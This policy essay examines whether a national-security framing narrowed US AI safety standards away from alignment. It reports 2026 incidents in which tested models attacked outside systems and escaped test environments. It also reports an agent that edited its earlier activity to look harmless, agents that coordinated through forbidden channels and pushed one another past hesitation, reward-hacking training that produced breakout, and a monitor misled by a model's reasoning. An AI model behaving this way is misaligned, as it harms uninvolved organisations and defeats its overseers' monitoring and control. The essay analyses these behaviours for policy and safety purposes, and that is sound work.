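Testers can also miss misalignment by looking in the wrong place. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four earlier models working as coding assistants. Those tests did not reveal misalignment in hacking challenges. Anthropic admits that its own pre-release audits also missed this problem, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

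After the incidents, the company built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took similar actions in about 30%. In the British scenarios, the two newer models had attacked outsiders in only 1% and 0.3% of runs. A misalignment rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are used, much as an attack success rate depends on which attacks are tried.

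Developers can train an agent to resist hijacking by ignoring instructions that appear in the data it reads. This wouldn't have helped in the billing dispute, where the only instruction came from the agent's own manager. It could help when agents mislead one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that adopted goals from other agents through a channel they were not supposed to have. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm and paused, and another then told it to proceed and set a deadline. An agent that treated such messages as untrusted data would have been harder to mislead.

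Robustness against attackers might also conflict with protection against misalignment. An agent that distrusts any instruction it finds partway through a task could dismiss a genuine correction that arrives the same way. Developers would have to give it a reliable way to recognize the people who are allowed to stop it.

**Interpretability** is, in principle, the method that transfers best. A hidden trigger planted by a supplier and a harmful goal learned in training are both inside the model, and researchers may be able to find either before it causes trouble. The results from 2026 are modest. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak signs that some of its statements about being in a simulation didn't match its internal state or were more confident than that state justified. Such findings can supplement other evidence, but an official couldn't approve or reject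 a model based on them.

UK AISI discovered its incident because ordinary security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems. The monitoring worked without anyone having to know whether a person or a model was responsible. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would also have blocked the three main incidents, although the company designed them to stop customer misuse.

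A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness, did worse. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated. Many attacks also leave such a monitor little to read. In the British experiment, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Monitoring actions and network traffic therefore carries over from attackers to misalignment better than monitoring reasoning does, at least for models that reason in this biased way.

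Somebody must also understand what an alarm means. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on June 27, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Another team had noticed related behavior a month earlier. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team then blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected system. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The repairs would have made sense against an intruder, but they left the models in place, and the models kept looking for a way around the rules.

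Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the theft of a model and a model's own escape as related dangers. Some measures reduce both, such as giving fewer accounts access to the weights and blocking outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI isolated the weights of the research model that had driven most of its incident. But in all of these incidents, the models' own developers or invited testers were running them, and none of the models had been stolen.

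### Treating a misaligned agent as an insider

The Future of Life Institute's phrase "synthetic insider threat" looked more apt after that summer. UK AISI concluded that harm may arise when capable agents with privileged access exceed their authorization, as well as when people misuse public models.

Access limits and human approval requirements work whatever an agent's motives. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) applies the same idea to test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. On that view, security can prevent much of the damage from misalignment even if it can't prevent the misalignment itself.

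Restricting dangerous access works best when the agent doesn't need that access. A model taking a hacking test can usually do without the internet, but an office agent that handles billing has to email contractors. If it may also attach customer records, an email that leaks them can look like an ordinary one.

AI agents are also more numerous and more alike than human insiders. A company with one dishonest clerk can usually rely on the others, but copies of a model share its faults. OpenAI's agents also pooled their discoveries and divided up the work. Misaligned agents do not always behave like guilty employees. The models in Anthropic's four incidents did not try to hide what they had done, but the agent in the British test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it. A program that looked mainly for concealment would have caught only the agent in the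 British test.

The main weakness of the insider approach is that containment and monitoring, in Anthropic's words, "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". The company has started to look for the cause in training. In one experiment, it trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which earlier models had cheated, or could have, to get a high score. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A fault in alignment had thus weakened a safeguard against misuse, so alignment work can also improve security.

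Before that training, the same model behaved much less badly in the simulations, as did several of the company's public models. Anthropic also found that adding exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning. OpenAI traced part of its own incident to agents that rarely gave up: 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Possible remedies include teaching agents to report that a task can't be done and removing exercises that reward cheating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accordingly lists work on alignment separately from measures to secure its infrastructure and monitor its models.

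## Is the framing the cause of the shift?

American testers have concentrated on hackers and weapons, and such tests miss many of the ways a model can misbehave on its own. A national-security framing might explain that choice, but any of four other changes within two years could have produced similar documents. The presidency changed hands, the new government set out to remove regulation, AI companies lobbied it, and models became very good at breaking into computers.

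### What the document counts show

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by CSET, and include bills that never passed as well as laws, orders and agency guidance. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of 24 risks. A document generally needed at least a paragraph on what somebody should do about a risk to count as covering it in detail.

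| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |

Nearly nine times as many documents mention security flaws and attacks as mention misalignment. But documents that mention misalignment cover it in detail about as often as those that mention security do (26% against 22%). The gap therefore comes mostly from whether officials and lawmakers raise misalignment at all, though only ten documents cover it in detail, too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

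This count uses "robustness" in the broad sense, which doesn't imply an attacker. It also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. The collection ends before Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11, two of the most important texts for this question.

The scores come from a larger project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which covers about 1,000 AGORA documents. In that collection too, security flaws, governance failures and lack of robustness are among the most widely covered risks. The least covered include the welfare of AI systems and risks from groups of interacting agents. Misalignment is among neither the most nor the least covered risks. This agreement adds little confidence, because both studies use the same archive and scoring method.

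Before using a model to score the whole archive, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses governance language, so the true number of documents on misalignment could be below 38. The initiative also cautions that the archive is mostly American texts, most of them federal and many only proposed.

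Neither study compares framings. A security framing could explain the low count for misalignment over six years and parts of three presidential terms, but so could the simpler possibility that nobody knew how to write rules for misalignment.

### How to split the data

Comparing documents by framing would test whether framing caused the shift better than comparing those from before and after January 20, 2025, when the presidency changed hands, though the comparison by date would be easier. One group of readers could classify the reasons each document gives without seeing its requirements, while another group classified the requirements without seeing the reasons. Otherwise, readers who expect security documents to ignore alignment might classify the requirements to fit that expectation.

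A rough substitute exists, because the model also recorded which sectors each document mentions. National security appears in 415 of the 684 documents (61%), but Hung and colleagues report that it appears in only 44% of the 91 documents that mention false or misleading information. Those figures imply that about 10% of the documents that mention national security also mention misinformation, compared with 19% of the others, so their focus is narrower for at least that risk.

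The same calculation would be less conclusive for misalignment because it would detect only a large effect. If national security made no difference, about 23 of the 38 documents on misalignment should mention it, and chance could easily produce any number from about 17 to 29. A document can also mention the armed forces without appealing to national security as its reason, for example in a bill about soldiers' medical privacy.

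Sorting texts by framing is difficult. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, chose 91 policies as model examples of five aims, including safety and national security. Their software split each policy into 200-word passages and scored how closely the passages matched a description of each aim in meaning. The 20 safety policies averaged about 53 out of 100 on safety and about 55 on national security, so they matched the national-security description at least as closely as the safety one.

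By contrast, the published scores of the 19 national-security policies average about 50 for national security and only 42 for safety. More than half of those policies deal with exports, which explains part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that people who write about safety usually bring in security, while those who write about security can more easily leave safety out.

Part of the overlap comes from the descriptions, since both include cybersecurity. Neither description has an item for alignment, so the scores can't show whether alignment became a lower priority. The scores also record only whether a subject is present, so an order that abolishes a test could score about as high as one that creates it.

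Carvão and colleagues classed seven sections of the 2025 AI Action Plan as safety policies, and all seven scored higher on national security than on safety, whereas California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act scored higher on safety. The plan's section on interpretability, the research most useful for detecting misalignment, also scored highest on national security, even though they had classed it as industrial policy. The plan therefore used a security framing to promote some of the research that this framing supposedly pushes aside.

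Carvão and colleagues also ran their method and two commercial language models on 883 AGORA documents. The three disagreed about how to divide documents between safety and national security, though they mostly agreed on how many belonged to the other categories. Anyone sorting the archive by framing should therefore let a document have more than one framing.

### How a framing could change priorities

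A framing can affect tests and standards only through people's decisions, such as which agency takes the lead. Guo and Zhang argue that securitization explains how AI gets onto the agenda, but existing institutions determine what happens next, because officials turn a new threat into the kind of problem they already know how to handle. Executive Order 14409 fits this account well, since it gave the main decision to the NSA's director and made hacking ability the test.

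Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the questions that security officials raise once they become involved. One is whether anyone can train out a model's guardrails after a company publishes its weights. They can, which is why the filters that satisfied the administration in the case of Fable 5 would not work for an open model. The question is a good one, but it concerns what an enemy would do with the model. An official who asked only that question would overlook the office agent that sent a contractor the customer file. An agency's staff may matter more than the framing, though, since Britain's institute kept its alignment researchers when it put "security" in its name.

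Another decision is what to classify. Secrecy excludes outside researchers without security clearances, including many who study alignment at universities and nonprofits. It doesn't directly favor hacking tests over alignment tests, because an agency could run either in secret. Secrecy also makes policy harder to criticize. One anonymous national-security expert urged Carvão and colleagues to drop national security from their instrument, partly because of the "we can't tell you how" nature of such policy.

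Hung and colleagues note that their collection may be missing classified documents. If officials have been testing for loss of control in secret, they neglect it less than the public record suggests.

Officials also choose which experts to listen to, and security experts don't all have the same concerns. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a policy memorandum, warns that a misaligned model with access to classified systems "could deliberately lie". It proposes that developers give the government structured evidence that their custom-built models are unlikely to be misaligned, and unlikely to cause harm if they are. Testers would set acceptable failure rates in advance.

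The memorandum presents misalignment as a threat to reliability and "governability", two principles that American defense and intelligence agencies already use. It appeared eight months before NSPM-11, and there is no evidence that it led to NSPM-11. But it shows that an expert can argue for alignment entirely in the military's terms.

Finally, officials find it easier to act against a threat when they can identify an adversary, such as a foreign company to sanction or a foreign army to blame. A model's misaligned behavior has no hostile government behind it, and the company responsible may be one that the same officials want to win the AI race. This would help explain why the American testing center published so much more about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of American ones. The break-ins of summer 2026 may have changed the politics somewhat, because they turned misalignment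 from an abstract possibility into something that specific models had done to specific organizations.

### Does race rhetoric turn safety into a cost?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should win the AI race first and deal with safety later. Once officials see each month saved as a gain in national security, a safety measure that takes a month looks like a loss of security, whether it guards against hijacking or deception. His argument implies that governments will neglect both robustness and alignment, rather than favor one over the other.

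Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the sacrifice and disputes all of them. The first is that a lead will last. He cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. CAISI later estimated the lead at eight months, so the gap didn't close for good, but eight months is still short. If a country skipped safety work to stay ahead, its rival would acquire the same dangerous abilities within a year.

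The second assumption is that rules slow companies down substantially. Abiri's best counterexample is American drug regulation. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, starting with a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees. The reforms gave reviewers more resources and fixed deadlines, neither of which the American AI testing center has.

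Some of his other evidence supports his argument less well. To show that China also regulates AI, he points out that a security assessment held up Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, a serious delay in a race where the lead is eight months. He also concedes that poorly designed rules can do harm, as when American banking reforms raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His evidence shows that a well-funded review can be quick, but not that companies can comply with every rule at little cost.

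The third assumption is that reaching the most powerful systems first makes a country safer. Abiri replies that deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely, and would eventually leave countries racing to deploy systems that nobody can control. He thus treats loss of control as a national-security problem himself, and objects more to the idea of a race than to the language of security.

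In the United States, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which was justified mainly by competition, called for none of the technical safety properties. Executive Order 14409, which was justified mainly by security, at least called for a hacking test. Framing AI as a race seems to be worse for safety in general, while framing it as a security matter determines which part of safety gets attention.

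### Is security the only argument that works?

People who use security language to promote AI safety can argue that some governments won't act on any other grounds. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how quickly the White House changed its mind. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By the spring of 2026, the administration was discussing a government review of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump officials had mocked.

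According to the column, what changed was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. The White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models early. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on the columnist's judgment.

Conservative groups made the same shift while remaining hostile to earlier safety policy. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* says the government should reject "safetyism" and "doomerism", but also argues that recent AI capabilities require another look at national security. An article in Lawfare argues for AI research in similar terms, calling for "dominance by understanding" and more money for NIST, which houses the testing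 center.

Some advocates use the national-security framing deliberately. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a forum post, advises people who want safety measures to publicize the incidents most likely to persuade a nontechnical skeptic who cares about national security.

The defense is convincing about whether this administration would act, since arguments about public safety had failed to persuade it, but less convincing about what the administration would do. The first result was a test of hacking ability, which left out the alignment problems that many of these advocates care about. If advocates publicize only incidents that resemble attacks, officials may conclude that attacks are the whole problem. They would not hear about an agent that leaked a customer file because its manager set a deadline, even though such failures may be much more common.

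NSPM-11 is better evidence for the strategy because it extended the security argument to steerability within days of the hacking test. That extension applied only to military and intelligence AI.

### What the rival explanations predict

If the security framing caused the shift, standards should have given alignment lower priority whenever officials adopted that framing, even when nothing else changed. Under the other explanations, the shift would have happened at different times, and different safety properties would have lost priority.

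| Explanation | When priorities should change | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Security framing | Whenever officials justify their work by hostile actors | Properties involving an attacker gain at the expense of alignment |
| Change of administration | From January 2025 | Whatever the previous government favored loses support |
| Deregulation | From January 2025 | Duties on companies disappear, whatever they protect against, while government research and purchasing rules survive |
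| Industry lobbying | After companies make requests | Policy follows what companies ask for |
| Models with strong hacking ability | From the spring of 2026 | Testing returns and concentrates on hacking |

The change of administration best explains the treatment of fairness. Mentioning diversity in a framework doesn't particularly help or hinder an attacker, so the security framing doesn't explain why Trump's Action Plan called for deletions from NIST's framework. The change of administration is also consistent with the loss of Biden's tests of "system autonomy".

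But some of the narrowing came before the change of president, in NIST's 2024 list of generative AI risks and in the subjects named for the TRAINS taskforce. The change also can't explain why testing before release came back in 2026 under the same president who had dropped it.

Deregulation accounts for much of what happened in 2025. The Action Plan's introduction, as reproduced by the defense think tank CNAS (2025), calls for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that the United States can innovate faster than its competitors. In May 2025, the government dropped the AI Diffusion rule, including a requirement to secure model weights that security officials would have welcomed. Interpretability research survived, as one would expect under deregulation, because it places no duty on companies. The government also kept its power to set conditions for the AI it buys.

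Deregulation alone cannot explain why the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Officials were evidently willing to regulate when they saw a threat to national security.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. According to Abiri, in March 2025 OpenAI asked for a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between government and industry, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. The voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 closely resembles OpenAI's request, although the order came 15 months later.

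The companies made those requests after Trump had rescinded Biden's order and announced his own policy, so the requests can't have caused the initial turn. Companies may have lobbied privately before then, but that would leave no such record. They also lost important disputes, including Anthropic's with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, and they didn't consistently ask the government to ignore dangers. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, and OpenAI listed alignment among the threats to national security on the day Trump signed his own order. Lobbying is therefore a good explanation for why the process is voluntary, but a poor one for why it leaves out alignment.

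The arrival of models with strong hacking ability best explains the timing of the 2026 order. Less than a year after Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the testing center, officials wanted to see new models before the public did. The technology had changed under the same president with the same stated aims. Hacking was also the new danger officials faced, which could explain the order's focus on it without the national-security framing. A government concerned only with public safety might also have tested for hacking first.

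However, Lutnick's list of risks put cybersecurity first and omitted autonomy in June 2025, long before Mythos, so new abilities can't explain those choices. And if officials simply respond to whatever danger appears, we would expect them to have added tests of models' conduct after July 2026, when several models attacked organizations that had nothing to do with their tasks. The center's known publications since then have dealt mainly with misuse. The government may have responded in ways outsiders can't see, because its framework for new models is secret.

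### What is left for the framing to explain

The clearest evidence that the framing has an effect comes from the government's own testing and purchasing. Deregulation and lobbying matter less there, because officials who write rules for military AI mainly impose duties on themselves. Even so, NSPM-11 requires steerability but doesn't name it in the testing instructions, and CAISI treated models' cheating only as a measurement problem.

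Immature methods could account for both cases. Fairness can help separate that explanation from the security framing, because it is easy to test but involves no enemy. The testing center dropped fairness in 2025, which the framing could explain, but so could the change of administration. Britain's institute is better evidence because it dropped bias when it took its new name, without a change of government. This suggests that a security framing can narrow the subjects an agency covers even when methods are available, though the British institute kept alignment.

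The framing was probably not the main cause of the American retreat in 2025, since measures against attackers disappeared along with the rest. It had more influence on what officials built afterward, through the agency they put in charge and the secrecy that came with it. The White House wants frontier developers to hire safety auditors by December 31, and what those auditors have to check will be another test. If they have to check only for hacking, theft and misuse, the framing will look more important. If they also have to check whether models deceive their developers or exceed their instructions, the summer's incidents will have mattered more than how officials described them.
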